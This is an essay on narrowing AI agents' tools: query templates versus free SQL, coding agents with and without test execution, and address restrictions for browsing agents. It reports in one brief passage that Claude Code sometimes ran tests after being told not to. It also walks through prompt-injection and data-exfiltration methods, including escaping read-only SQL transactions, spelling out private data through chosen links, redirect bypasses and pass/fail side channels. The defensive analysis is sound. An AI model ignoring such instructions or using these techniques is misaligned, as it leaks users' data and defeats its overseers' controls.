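MITRE's *CWE-89* attributes SQL injection to the fact that SQL makes no real distinction between control and data. A query is a single string, and only punctuation shows where a value starts and ends. Suppose a tool joins the developer's SQL to a customer name that the agent supplies. For a customer called O'Brien, the database receives:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE customer = 'O'Brien'
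```

SQL marks the start and end of a piece of text with apostrophes. The database therefore takes `O` as the whole name, tries to read the rest as SQL, and reports an error. This error is harmless, but if an attacker chose a name in which the text after the apostrophe was valid SQL, the database would execute it.

With a placeholder, the tool sends the query and the name separately:

```text
Query:  SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE customer = $1
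Value:  O'Brien
```

*Message Flow*, part of the manual for the PostgreSQL database, describes how a parameterised query is sent and run. The tool first sends a "Parse" message with the query text. The database works out the query's structure and stores the result as a prepared statement. A "Bind" message then supplies the values, and an "Execute" message runs the query. The database has finished parsing the SQL before it receives the name O'Brien, so it treats the apostrophe as an ordinary character. The name can affect which rows the query finds and how the database plans the search, but it can't add a condition, another table or a second command.

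This protection depends on the developer writing the query text. If the agent writes the whole query, it can ask for any table, whether or not the database prepares the statement first.

Placeholders also protect only the SQL engine. *Parameterized query tools usage examples*, from the query software company Starburst, includes a query that binds the agent's text to a placeholder and then uses it as a regular expression. The text can't change the SQL, but the regular expression engine, a less powerful interpreter, still processes it. This is presumably why the example limits the text to 100 characters.

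### What a placeholder cannot stand for

A database can't analyse a query without knowing which tables and columns it uses. PostgreSQL does this analysis when it prepares a statement, so the query text must already include their names. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* also lists the sort order as something placeholders can't cover.

Enumerated parameters can fill this gap. The agent chooses "region", "product" or "month", and the tool looks up the matching column name in the developer's code. OWASP recommends this lookup for table names, and a boolean for sort order. A tool with three groupings, three calculations and two sort orders can produce only 18 query structures, so the developer can read and test each one.

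Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases lets developers offer such queries to agents as tools. A tool for sales figures might look like this:

```yaml
kind: tool
name: regional_sales
type: postgres-sql
source: sales-db
description: Total sales for one region in one year
statement: |
  SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales
  WHERE region = $1 AND sale_year = $2
parameters:
  - name: region
    type: string
    description: Sales region
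    allowedValues: ["North", "South", "East", "West"]
  - name: year
    type: integer
    description: Four-digit year
    minValue: 2020
    maxValue: 2026
```

The agent can make 28 different calls, one for each pair of region and year. The project added lists of allowed values and number ranges in version 0.18.0 in October 2025, according to a copy of its changelog on Glama, a directory of MCP servers.

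Google's manual page for this type of tool, *postgres-sql*, also describes "template parameters", which insert the agent's text into the SQL before the database parses it. They can supply a table name, but Google warns that they make injection easier and recommends only the basic parameters. A developer who needs template parameters should restrict them to a list of allowed values.

Binding a value correctly doesn't ensure that the user has a right to ask about it. OWASP points out that an attacker can replace one legal value with another, such as a different customer's number. The Toolbox can prevent this by taking the value from the user's sign-in token, a feature that Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* calls authenticated parameters. If a shop's support agent looks up orders this way, the model never supplies the customer number, so neither a mistake nor an injected instruction can change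 it.

Starburst's tools allow more variety. In one example, the agent picks one of three functions, a column that must exist in the named table, and a limit between 1 and 1,000 rows. But Starburst also offers parameters that accept a whole SQL query or expression. In another example, dates go into placeholders, but a query written by the agent goes straight into the statement. A reviewer should therefore check the type of every parameter, even if the tool is described as "parameterized".

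### Four interfaces for a sales question

Suppose a manager asks, "Which region's sales fell most last quarter?" A developer could give the agent any of four interfaces:

| Interface | What the agent supplies | What it can ask | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed query templates | values for placeholders | questions the developer foresaw | nothing if the templates only read, though it can reveal whatever they return |
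| Semantic layer | names of approved measures and dimensions, and values for filters | combinations of those measures and dimensions | nothing in the database, though some combinations can reveal private facts |
| Free SQL under a read-only account | a complete query | anything the readable tables can answer | it can reveal any readable data and slow the database with heavy queries |
| Shell with database access | any command | the same questions, plus analysis with other programs and files | anything the shell's process and the database account may change |

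The `regional_sales` tool can't answer the question because it reports whole years. The developer would have to write another template for quarters.

A semantic layer is a set of measures and dimensions whose definitions people have approved. A measure is something to calculate, such as net sales (sales after refunds), and a dimension is a way to divide it, such as region or quarter. The agent requests net sales by region and quarter, and software writes the SQL. With 20 measures and 15 dimensions, people have to approve only 35 definitions, but an agent that picks one measure and two dimensions can request 2,100 different tables of figures (20 measures × 105 pairs of dimensions). The agent can't find out whether sales fell because a competitor opened nearby if the definitions don't cover competitors.

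The definitions also fix the meaning of terms like "sales". The word might refer to orders placed or to payments received minus refunds, and an agent writing its own SQL could choose the wrong one. But approving each definition separately doesn't make every combination safe. If only one person in the Leeds office is an accountant, then average salary by office and job reveals that person's salary. The software could block reports on groups below a certain size.

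An agent that can write its own SQL can follow up an unexpected result without waiting for a developer. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool that allows this, with one text argument that can contain several SQL statements. The tool's schema doesn't limit which tables the statements use or whether they change data, so those limits have to come from the database account's permissions. Where an account needs only part of a table, OWASP recommends giving it access to a view, which is a stored query that the account can use like a table. The view can leave out columns such as home addresses.

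An agent with a shell isn't limited to SQL. If it can read the database password from a file, it can connect with another program and bypass every check in the SQL tool. The database account's permissions would still apply, but they wouldn't protect the other files and services that the agent can access through the shell.

Templates can also limit how much data an agent changes. For example, a template that cancels the order with a given number can wrongly cancel at most one order per call, even if the model chooses the wrong number. If the model could write its own SQL and had permission to change data, leaving out one condition could cancel every order in the table.

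### Faults in the reference servers

In 2025, security researchers described flaws in two database servers that Anthropic had published as reference examples for MCP.

The Postgres server let the agent write any SQL but was supposed to be read-only. It ran the agent's SQL inside a read-only transaction, a group of operations in which PostgreSQL refuses any change. According to Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), the database library accepted several statements in one string, so the agent's SQL could end the transaction and then run more statements without the restriction.

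The repair sends the agent's text as a prepared statement, which limits each call to one SQL statement because PostgreSQL accepts only one in a Parse message. Parameterised queries use the same mechanism, but here it only limits the number of statements, and the agent still writes the whole statement. The repaired server also closes its database connection after each call. Previously, calls could share a connection, so one caller could change a setting that disrupted another's queries. Datadog also recommends using a database account with restricted privileges.

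A researcher first reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but never released the fixed package. The faulty version still had about 21,000 downloads a week when Datadog published its findings in August.

The SQLite server had the older fault of joining its input directly into SQL text. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a help desk where text in a customer's ticket could create a second ticket that appeared to have passed the usual checks. A support agent might then read the second ticket and follow instructions in it. Placeholders would have kept the text inside the original ticket, but the database would still have carried the customer's instructions to any model that later read that ticket.

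Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration outside the scope of its security programme, so it planned no official fix. Developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times by then. Trend Micro thinks many of the copies are probably in use, but the number of copies doesn't measure how many are in use.

Trend Micro advises developers to use placeholders and to list the permitted table names. However, its sample fix takes both the query text and the values from the agent, so it keeps ticket text out of the SQL only if the model puts that text in the right argument. The model can also still write a harmful query by mistake. For stronger protection, the developer has to write the query.

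Similar faults have continued to appear. The internet security company Akamai examined about 300 official MCP servers and found flaws in three that connect to databases. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reported that a list of forbidden SQL in one of its own Postgres servers was incomplete, so some queries could change data despite the read-only setting. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a more serious gap in the same server's checks, which let a query run operating system commands on the machine hosting the database if the customer managed that machine. Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws.

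That second flaw could have turned a tool for reading sales figures into the equivalent of a shell. Both AWS flaws arose because the software checked the text of a query to determine whether it was safe, and the checks missed some cases. AWS calls a database account with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database enforces the limits whatever SQL it receives. It also warns against connecting as an administrator, because that account can read stored credentials and bypasses the rules about which rows a user may see.

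### How many questions can templates answer?

There seems to be no published measurement of what share of real questions templates or semantic layers can answer. Elastic, which sells a search database, reports from practical experience in *Building effective database retrieval tools for context engineering* that tools wrapping a specific query were faster, cheaper and more reliable than tools that let the agent write its own. Its engineers still consider a general search tool mandatory, because developers can't foresee every question.

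Agents that write their own SQL can give wrong answers. Microsoft (2026) built several agents that turn questions into SQL and tested them on tasks derived from LiveSQLBench, a benchmark with realistically untidy databases. After various experiments, its custom agent reached an accuracy of about 75%.

Elastic found that grammar errors in generated queries fell from about 28% to about 4% when it replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The queries were in Elastic's own language, which is less familiar to models than SQL. A grammatically correct query can still give the wrong answer, for example by counting refunded orders as sales.

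If templates cover a share *c* of the questions, and the agent chooses the right template and values for a share *a* of those, it answers *c* × *a* of all questions correctly. When *c* is 60% and *a* is 95%, the agent answers 57% of questions correctly and 3% incorrectly, and refuses the remaining 40%. An agent that writes its own SQL with 75% accuracy would answer more questions correctly, but up to 25% of its answers would be wrong.

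Those values for *c* and *a* are illustrative, and Microsoft's test was probably harder than a typical week of sales questions. A company can measure its own *c* by checking a few hundred past questions against its proposed templates. It also has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. A manager can ask an analyst if the agent refuses, but may not notice a wrong total.

### Vercel's five queries

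Vercel, which sells hosting and software for AI applications, replaced most of its data agent's specialised tools with a shell. In *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* (December 2025), the company reported that the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and that the agent ran 3.5 times as fast and used 37% fewer tokens.

The old agent answered four of the five test queries correctly, and the new one answered all five. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would answer all five correctly about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

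Some of Vercel's other figures are also inconsistent. Its rounded token counts, 102,000 and 61,000, give a reduction of 40%. Vercel reports that the old agent averaged about 12 steps, but the agent took 100 steps on the query it failed, which alone would bring the average for five queries to at least 20. The published averages therefore can't all cover the same five runs.

The experiment also didn't compare query templates with a shell, because both agents had a tool for running SQL that they wrote themselves. The old agent had 16 other tools, for tasks such as searching the list of tables, planning a query and checking its syntax. The new agent's only other tool was a shell, which it used to read the files of a semantic layer. Those files served as documentation and didn't restrict its queries. Vercel had copied them into an isolated sandbox, where the shell ran.

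The improvement may have come mainly from having fewer tools. Elastic had a similar problem when it split database work among many small tools. The agent mixed up the tools and their order, and passing results between them filled its context. Elastic solved this by combining the tools into one search tool, without adding a shell. Vercel's agent mostly needed to find and read files, so two tools for searching and reading them might have worked just as well.

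Vercel says the change worked only because its semantic layer was already well documented. It expects the same design would only produce bad queries faster if the tables were badly named and the connections between them unexplained.

### SQL against a shell

A month later, Vercel worked on a more direct comparison with Ankur Goyal, chief executive of Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI systems. Vercel's *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (2026) describes three agents that answered questions about reports and proposed code changes from GitHub. One could write SQL, one had a shell, and one could only search and read files.

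| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Shell | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| File search and reading | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

The agent with the shell wrote elaborate commands but did worse than the one with simple file tools. These first results exaggerate its weakness. Some commands timed out because the shell software was slow with 68,000 files, the data had been loaded incorrectly, and five questions were ambiguous or had wrong expected answers. After these problems were fixed, the gap "narrowed considerably", but the text doesn't give the new scores or the number of questions.

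The researchers then gave one agent both SQL and a shell. It often ran a query and then checked the result by searching the files. They report that this agent was consistently 100% accurate, while the SQL agent sometimes made mistakes, but that it used about twice as many tokens as the SQL agent. They attribute its accuracy to the double-checking, although Goyal's own version (2026), published by Braintrust, describes the shell agent's checking as valuable "not for accuracy" but for exposing problems in the test. The checks consisted of searching files, which a read-only search tool could also do.

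Both tests used models from 2025, and both companies sell products that the tests help to promote. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that a data agent needs a shell to answer questions about well-structured data. Using SQL instead of a shell made the agent cheaper and, at first, far more accurate. Neither test included an agent limited to query templates, so they don't show how much utility an agent would lose by giving up free-form SQL as well.

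### Using templates and free SQL together

Elastic's solution is to offer templates for common questions and a general query tool for the rest. This improves reliability but weakens the confinement. If both tools use the same database account, the agent can ignore the templates and read or change anything the general tool allows.

A developer can avoid this by giving each tool its own account. The general tool could use a read-only account limited to a few database views. Those views would be on a separate copy of the database, so that a slow query doesn't hold up customers' orders. The agent would need templates to look up salaries and home addresses or to change any data. The sales manager could then ask almost anything about regions and products, but an unusual question about salaries would have to go to a person.

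Separate accounts don't stop prompt injection, because a customer's comment can contain an instruction whichever tool returns it. When totals are enough to answer the question, the tools can leave the comments out.

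## How much does a coding agent lose without free command execution?

Coding is the hardest case for a narrow interface because a coding agent has to write new programs, and the usual way to find out whether a program works is to run it. A data agent, by contrast, can often use queries that people wrote in advance. A developer who removes the shell but keeps the tests gains little, because an agent with only `write_file` and `run_tests` can still write any program and run it as a test.

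The developer can still decide whether the agent's programs run during its work, what they can reach, and how much of their output the agent sees. There are three main designs:

| Design | What the agent can do | What composition remains |
|---|---|---|
| Edit only | search, read and change files | the agent's code runs later, when a person or a build server runs the project |
| Disposable environment | run any command in an isolated copy of the project | anything inside the copy, and the finished change once someone runs it |
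| Separate test service | change files and request a test run | the agent's code runs on the service's machine, but only pass or fail for each test comes back |

### Editing without running anything

An edit-only agent has no tool that starts an interpreter on the files it changes, so its tool set is not effectively general on its own. The project is still a carrier, and many companies have a build server that automatically tests every proposed change. If the agent can propose a change and read the server's report, it can run code as it could with `run_tests`. A person therefore has to approve each change before the server runs it, or the company has to isolate the server. The edit tool should also refuse to change the files that contain the server's instructions.

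Reviewers can miss a malicious package. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked coding agent can refer to one in the code and leave the user to install it when the program fails to compile. A model can also invent a package name by mistake, which is dangerous if an attacker has registered that name. A list of approved packages blocks both, but adds a delay whenever the project needs a new one.

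A coding agent can get some feedback without running its code. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness, the software around a model that turns it into an agent. After each edit to a Python file, the harness reports problems such as syntax errors and undefined names, which its checker finds by only reading the code. A developer who copies this idea should choose a checker that doesn't load plug-ins or executable settings from the project, because the agent could write code in those files and the checker would run it.

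A language model can also predict what code would do. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had models judge whether two patches (sets of changes to a program) were equivalent. When the models had to state their premises and trace the program's steps, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on selected examples and reached 93% on patches that agents had written. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model predicts the results of commands and tests. Using those predictions to choose among several attempts raised an agent's success rate from 55.0% to 68.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, human-checked bug reports.

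A prediction of what code would do can't delete a file or contact a server, even if running the code would. But the prediction can be wrong, and a misleading comment in the code might influence it.

### Running tests in a disposable environment

In a disposable environment, the agent can keep its shell, so its tool set stays effectively general. The developer limits what the shell can reach by giving the agent a temporary copy of the project with no network connection and no passwords or keys. A destructive command damages only the copy.

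Some benchmarks already use parts of this design to keep their grading fair. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the agent works in an offline container, and a separate grader sees only the changes the agent recorded in Git. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026) discards the agent's container and tests the patch in a fresh one with the network off. A company can also let only the patch leave the environment. Copying out the whole folder would be unsafe because the agent may have changed `.git` settings that make Git run commands.

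Once someone accepts the agent's patch and runs the project, the agent's code runs with that person's permissions, just as it would with an edit-only agent. A disposable environment therefore protects the company's machines only while the agent is working.

Isolation also makes some work harder. The agent can't install a missing package or look up documentation, and tests that contact outside services fail, so the developer has to prepare a working environment in advance. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as recurring work, because every project and release needs its own tested setup. There seems to be no published comparison of the same coding agent with and without a network connection, so the effect on its usefulness is unknown.

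### Returning only pass or fail

A separate service can run the tests and report only pass or fail for each one, so the agent needs only editing tools and a tool that requests a test run. The service still executes whatever the agent wrote, so it needs the same isolation as a disposable environment. But the agent can no longer read what its program prints.

With 40 tests, each run returns at most 40 bits, so 50 runs return at most 2,000 bits, enough for about 300 characters of text. A program could therefore reveal a short secret through the pattern of passes and failures, which is another reason to keep secrets off the service's machine. The service should also report only on tests that people wrote, because an agent that could add its own tests could increase the number of bits per run without limit.

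Returning only pass or fail also blocks prompt injection through test output, which may include text that an outsider wrote in a package or sample file.

The agent's code might interfere with the tests used to grade it. To prevent this, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, restored the original version of every test file involved before grading and deleted any file the agent had created where a new test belonged. They also recorded a failure if the test runner found no tests. A service should likewise count a missing result as a failure, since the agent's code could stop the runner early.

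An ordinary program should run the tests, rather than a language model. *EGSS* (2026) uses a second language model, which has a shell, may repair the test setup, and reports how many test cases passed. That model can't reach files outside the test folder, but it reads the output of the agent's program, so a prompt injection in that output could influence the commands it runs and the results it reports.

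Pass or fail is the most common feedback from running code, according to the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026). This result doesn't show where or why a test failed. Some systems without a general shell give the agent more detail. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) has read-only search tools, a tool that replaces text in source files, and a verifier. The verifier compiles the program, runs it on the input that originally crashed it, and runs the project's tests. If any of these steps fails, the agent receives the output and tries again.

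That output is free text again. As a compromise, a service could return each failing test's number, an error type from a fixed list, and the file and line where the error occurred. The extra detail would show the agent where to look. For a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each and 20 error types, it carries about 25 bits per failing test. Nobody seems to have measured how much utility an agent loses with either this format or plain pass-or-fail results.

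### From purpose-built commands to a shell alone

Early results favoured specialised tools. In 2024, SWE-agent gave models purpose-built commands for working with code. Yang and colleagues report that these commands raised its success rate on SWE-bench by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell. The later mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a shell, yet it solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified. It also uses better models, so its result shows that newer models can do well without the special commands, but not that the commands never helped.

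Lin and colleagues analysed 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent could both run code. Depending on the model, SWE-agent ran tests an average of 3.2 to 7.5 times per task, and mini-SWE-agent 2.0 to 10.5 times.

Fan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by running four models in the same harness, each with a shell alone and with a shell plus seven typed tools. The typed tools read, write, edit, list and search files, and fetch web pages. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Three of the models are from the Nemotron-3 family and differ in size, given here in billions of parameters.

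| Benchmark | Model | Utility, typed tools and shell → shell alone | Cost per task, typed tools and shell → shell alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | $0.09 → $0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | $0.34 → $0.35 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | $2.33 → $1.11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4% | $3.14 → $1.72 |
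| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 30B | 13.5% → 3.4% | $0.14 → $0.02 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% → 23.6% | $0.28 → $0.41 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 550B | 44.9% → 50.6% | $2.43 → $1.70 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 37.1% → 43.8% | $2.22 → $2.75 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that typed tools help models that are weak at using a shell, while capable models work as well without them and at lower cost. The smallest model did worse with only a shell, which fits the conclusion about weak models, but part of its loss came from habitually calling tools it no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls.

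The second half rests mainly on the largest Nemotron model, the only one that did better and cost less with a shell alone on both benchmarks. Mistral had the highest success rate on SWE-bench Verified with typed tools but lost 23 points without them, and about a third of its shell-only runs on that benchmark ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench, it did better with the shell alone but cost more. The differences on Terminal-Bench are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once, and only the smallest model's change was statistically significant. The typed tools also came with their own instructions and the automatic checks after edits, so the figures compare whole interfaces, not just the tools.

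Both conditions include a shell, so the study doesn't measure how much an agent loses without one. Measuring that would have required a third condition with only the typed tools. Even with typed tools available, on SWE-bench Verified Mistral used the shell for 40.4% of its actions in the project, and on Terminal-Bench it did so for 71.9%. It may not have needed the shell for all of them, since a shell can also read and search files.

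Yang and colleagues' experiment also compared only tool sets that could run any program, so it doesn't measure how well an agent works without that ability. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 100 bug reports and 93 computing tasks. Each agent worked with its usual tools, with mainly a shell, and with a single tool that runs code. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points between the tool sets. Across four comparisons, the single tool cost between 24.6% less and 14.4% more than the cheaper of the other two sets. Only two of these differences were statistically significant, and both were savings.

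### Fixing bugs without running tests

Lin and colleagues come closest to measuring the loss. They tested three agents on 200 SWE-bench bugs, half from Lite and half from Verified, both without restrictions and with instructions not to run tests or project scripts. In the restricted mode, the packages that most tests need were also missing.

| Agent and model | Bugs | Utility with test runs | Utility without test runs |
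|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 64% | 63% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 67% | 64% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 73% | 74% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 75% | 73% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 6% | 7% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 14% | 13% |

Without free command execution, the two commercial agents lost an average of 1.25 percentage points. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens and about half the time. By comparison, typed handoffs cut a bug-fixing agent's utility from 68.3% to 45.0% in an experiment that also used GPT-5.2 and SWE-bench Lite tasks. The two experiments used different agents and selections of bugs, but they suggest the wording of a bug report matters much more to the agent than the ability to run tests.

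Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite being told not to. It got about one usable test result for every three tasks, compared with about five per task when unrestricted. The researchers therefore repeated the Verified tasks with test commands blocked in its settings. Claude Code solved 63 of the 100 bugs, four fewer than when it was allowed to run tests.

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, but a real loss of several points is still possible. The researchers could confirm that the two modes were within five points of each other only for Codex on Verified. The average may also hide opposite effects on small and large repairs. On the 87 Verified bugs that needed up to three separate changes, Claude Code solved 64 with test runs and 58 without. On the 13 that needed more, it solved three with test runs and six without. Thirteen bugs are too few to show that tests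 hinder large repairs, though Lin and colleagues suggest that long test reports may crowd out the agent's reasoning.

The loss is small partly because the agents often didn't need the feedback. The commercial agents finished between 54% and 66% of tasks with a single edit, and in the tasks they solved in both modes, they nearly always found the right file without running anything. The tests they chose also often passed on incorrect patches. Of the failed repairs that Claude Code had tested, 81% had passed at least one of its own test runs, as had all of Codex's.

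*FeatureArc* (2026) found a similar weakness when agents built software features in stages. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's own tests were passing when it stopped, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new feature, hardly more than the 50.4% for all stages. An agent might gain more from a service that runs good tests written by people than from a shell in which it runs its own.

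The models may also have seen some of the SWE-bench fixes during training, which would make testing less necessary. Lin and colleagues found that few patches from the two modes were identical, so the agents probably weren't reproducing memorized fixes word for word. They also point out that Qwen's training ended before SWE-bench Verified was released. That is weak evidence against memorization, because Verified is a selection from an older benchmark whose fixes were already public, and because Qwen solved too few bugs to show a loss.

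Even in the strict test, Claude Code kept a shell for reading and searching files. The settings blocked commands by name, which probably left other ways to run a program. Blocking test runs lowered the score by about one to four points on these bugs. The effect of removing the shell itself has not been measured. It may be small for bug fixing if typed tools can search and read files as well as a shell does, but Mistral's results show that changing the interface alone can reduce a model's successes by a third.

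The loss is probably greater in other kinds of programming. Lin and colleagues mention making a program faster, which requires timing it, and finding security flaws that appear only while a program runs. Terminal-Bench tasks take place on a command line, so many would be impossible without one. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write checkers that detect a particular security flaw in source code. The agents could compile and test their checkers, but on average only 78% of the submitted checkers compiled, and only 32% passed the full evaluation. An edit-only agent would have no compiler messages to help it fix its errors.

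## How can a browsing agent's tools be narrowed, and at what price?

A browsing agent visits websites to find information or to do tasks such as booking a train. It rarely needs to run a program it has written, so its developer can usually leave out the shell. The tool that opens web pages is harder to narrow. It takes a web address, which is a free-form string that names a page and also sends any text the agent puts in it to the server's owner.

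### Fetching a page sends a message

In an example from OpenAI, opening a car search link reveals to the search service that the user lives in London, which the service has a good reason to know. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a harmful version, in which an attacker uses a hostile page to persuade the model to request a web address that contains private data. Websites commonly log requested addresses, so the site's owner can read the data in the log. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background, for example when the agent loads an image. The requested page doesn't have to exist, since a server can log a request that it answers with an error.

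This can also happen without an attacker. An agent that searches the web for a sentence from a confidential contract sends that sentence to the search company. The handbook agent's `fetch_page` can send out anything in the agent's context, even though it looks like a tool for reading.

Developers can restrict addresses in four main ways:

| Rule | What the agent can open | What still gets through |
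|---|---|---|
| Known sources | addresses that the user supplied or a search returned | the choice among those addresses |
| Numbered links | links on the current page | the choice among links that the page's owner wrote |
| Listed sites | any address on an approved site | any text, to the owners of approved sites and sometimes beyond them through redirects |
| Public index | exact addresses that a separate crawler has already found | the choice among indexed pages |

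A list of sites limits who can receive a message, and the other rules limit what the message can contain, so a developer can get more protection by combining the list with one of the other rules.

### Addresses from known sources

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that accepts an address only if it has already appeared in a user's message, a result from one of the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch result. The model therefore can't fetch an address it made up, whether deliberately or by mistake. Anthropic still warns of "residual risk" and advises against using the tool where the model handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data.

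When the tool appeared in September 2025, Willison, in *Claude API*, regretted that it didn't limit the agent to addresses from the user's prompts. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul later exploited the looser rule to make Claude's chat version reveal a user's name, home city and employer. The tool could follow links on pages it had fetched, so a site could offer a separate link for each letter, and the agent's choices spelled out the answers. The rule allowed all of these links because they appeared on the site's own pages. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

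Developers who build their own agents have to make that change themselves. According to Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a newer edition of the documentation in Chinese, fetched pages remain a permitted source by default, but developers can exclude them with the `url_sources` setting.

The same setting can stop the model from using other tools to get an address permitted. A tool that runs the model's code returns whatever the code prints, so the model can make an address permitted by printing it. It can do the same with a file tool by saving an address and reading it back. The developer can exclude particular tools as sources or, more safely, use an allowlist of the tools that count.

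Anthropic's tool also refuses URLs longer than 250 characters. It refuses URLs that seem to contain a password or key, unless that password or key came from the developer's instructions or the user. These checks do little to protect a home address or a medical diagnosis, which are short and don't look like passwords. The developer can cap the number of fetches, but the cap applies to only one turn, so developers need their own counter to limit fetches across turns.

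With the strictest useful settings, the handbook agent could open only pages that a staff member named or a search returned. It could read a government page on parental leave but couldn't follow that page's link to the application form. It would have to find the form through another search or ask someone for the address.

### Numbered links

Anthropic's *Browser use tool* lets an agent operate a browser. When the agent reads a page, the developer's software gives each link, button and text box a reference such as `ref_2`, which the agent can use to click that element. These references are handles, but the page's owner decides where the links lead. On a page with 64 links, each click can reveal up to 6 bits to an owner who wrote the links for that purpose. Numbered links therefore work well on sites the developer trusts, but on hostile sites they have the weakness that Paul found.

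By default, the agent can also type any address or text, so the references alone don't confine it. The developer can switch off the `type` and `key` tools and have their software accept only the words "back", "forward" and "reload" for `navigate`, which otherwise also accepts an address. This turns a free-form string into an enumerated parameter. The software has to enforce these limits itself, because Anthropic warns that the model may still call a tool that the developer has switched off.

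### Listed sites and indexed pages

Anthropic's fetch tool can also take a list of approved domains. According to Anthropic, each entry covers all subdomains, and a developer can narrow it to one section of a site. The narrower form is safer if the site lets the public create pages, since an outsider might own a page elsewhere on the site. Anthropic also warns about domain names that contain look-alike letters from another alphabet.

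Redirects can get around a list of approved sites. OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on an approved site and end on an attacker's. If the approved site takes the destination from the link, the link can also carry private text to the attacker. The software should check every address in the redirect chain before following it, just as a file tool should check where a path really leads.

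Under OpenAI's own rule, the agent can automatically open an address only if OpenAI's crawler has already recorded that exact address on the open web. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If the address isn't recorded, OpenAI's software prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. Redirects matter less under this rule because the agent can't add anything to an address that must match exactly.

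OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the same protection for page visits in Atlas, the company's browser, and for searches and page visits in its Deep Research agent. If a request would send information from the conversation to an outside party, the software either blocks the request or shows the user that information.

An agent can still leak information through its choice of indexed pages. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that a site with 36 indexed pages has one for every letter and digit, and that a larger site could offer a vocabulary of thousands. The security blog suggests letting the agent request each address only once per session, or answering repeated requests from a stored copy. Otherwise, the site's owner could learn more with every visit. With either measure, the owner of a 36-page site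 could learn at most about 140 bits per session from which pages the agent opened and in what order. If the requests arrived out of order, the limit would fall to 36 bits, one for each page.

### Text typed into forms

None of these rules controls what an agent types on a page it is allowed to open. Search boxes, comment fields and order forms all send text to the site's owner. Some forms put that text in the next page's URL, where a check could catch it, but others send it separately.

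The developer can let the agent tick boxes and choose from menus without letting it type. This is enough to select a train ticket, but not to enter a passenger's name. For personal details, the agent could choose a label such as "delivery address", and software could fill in the stored value on approved sites only. A message to a hotel has to be free text, so a person should read it before the agent sends it.

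An agent can also do harm without sending any new text. In a signed-in browser, one click may cancel a subscription. Anthropic recommends a separate account with few privileges for tasks that require signing in, and human confirmation for any change to the account.

### What the address rules cost

OpenAI says strict site lists are a problem because people use far more than a handful of popular sites, and frequent false alarms can train them to approve warnings without thinking. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's documentation reports how many legitimate tasks their rules prevent.

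OpenAI's index probably works best for articles and other pages that are the same for every visitor. It is unlikely to include an address containing a user's own search filters, even if the user wouldn't mind sharing them. Some sites ask OpenAI not to index them, and OpenAI then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites.

A company can use its past tasks to estimate what share an agent could still finish if limited to a list of allowed sites. If the list includes 90% of the sites that tasks need, and each task needs three sites, the agent can finish about 73% of tasks (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The true share may be higher because sites that people use together are likely to be on the list together.

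Public benchmarks tend to understate how useful an allowlist of sites can be. *WebFovea* (2026) describes WebRetriever, a benchmark with 1,550 tasks on 800 websites. If the tasks are spread evenly, an allowlist of 100 of those sites would cover about one task in eight. Most offices probably use far fewer sites than a benchmark designed for variety.

### Elements, functions or the whole screen

The developer also has to decide how the agent acts once a page is open.

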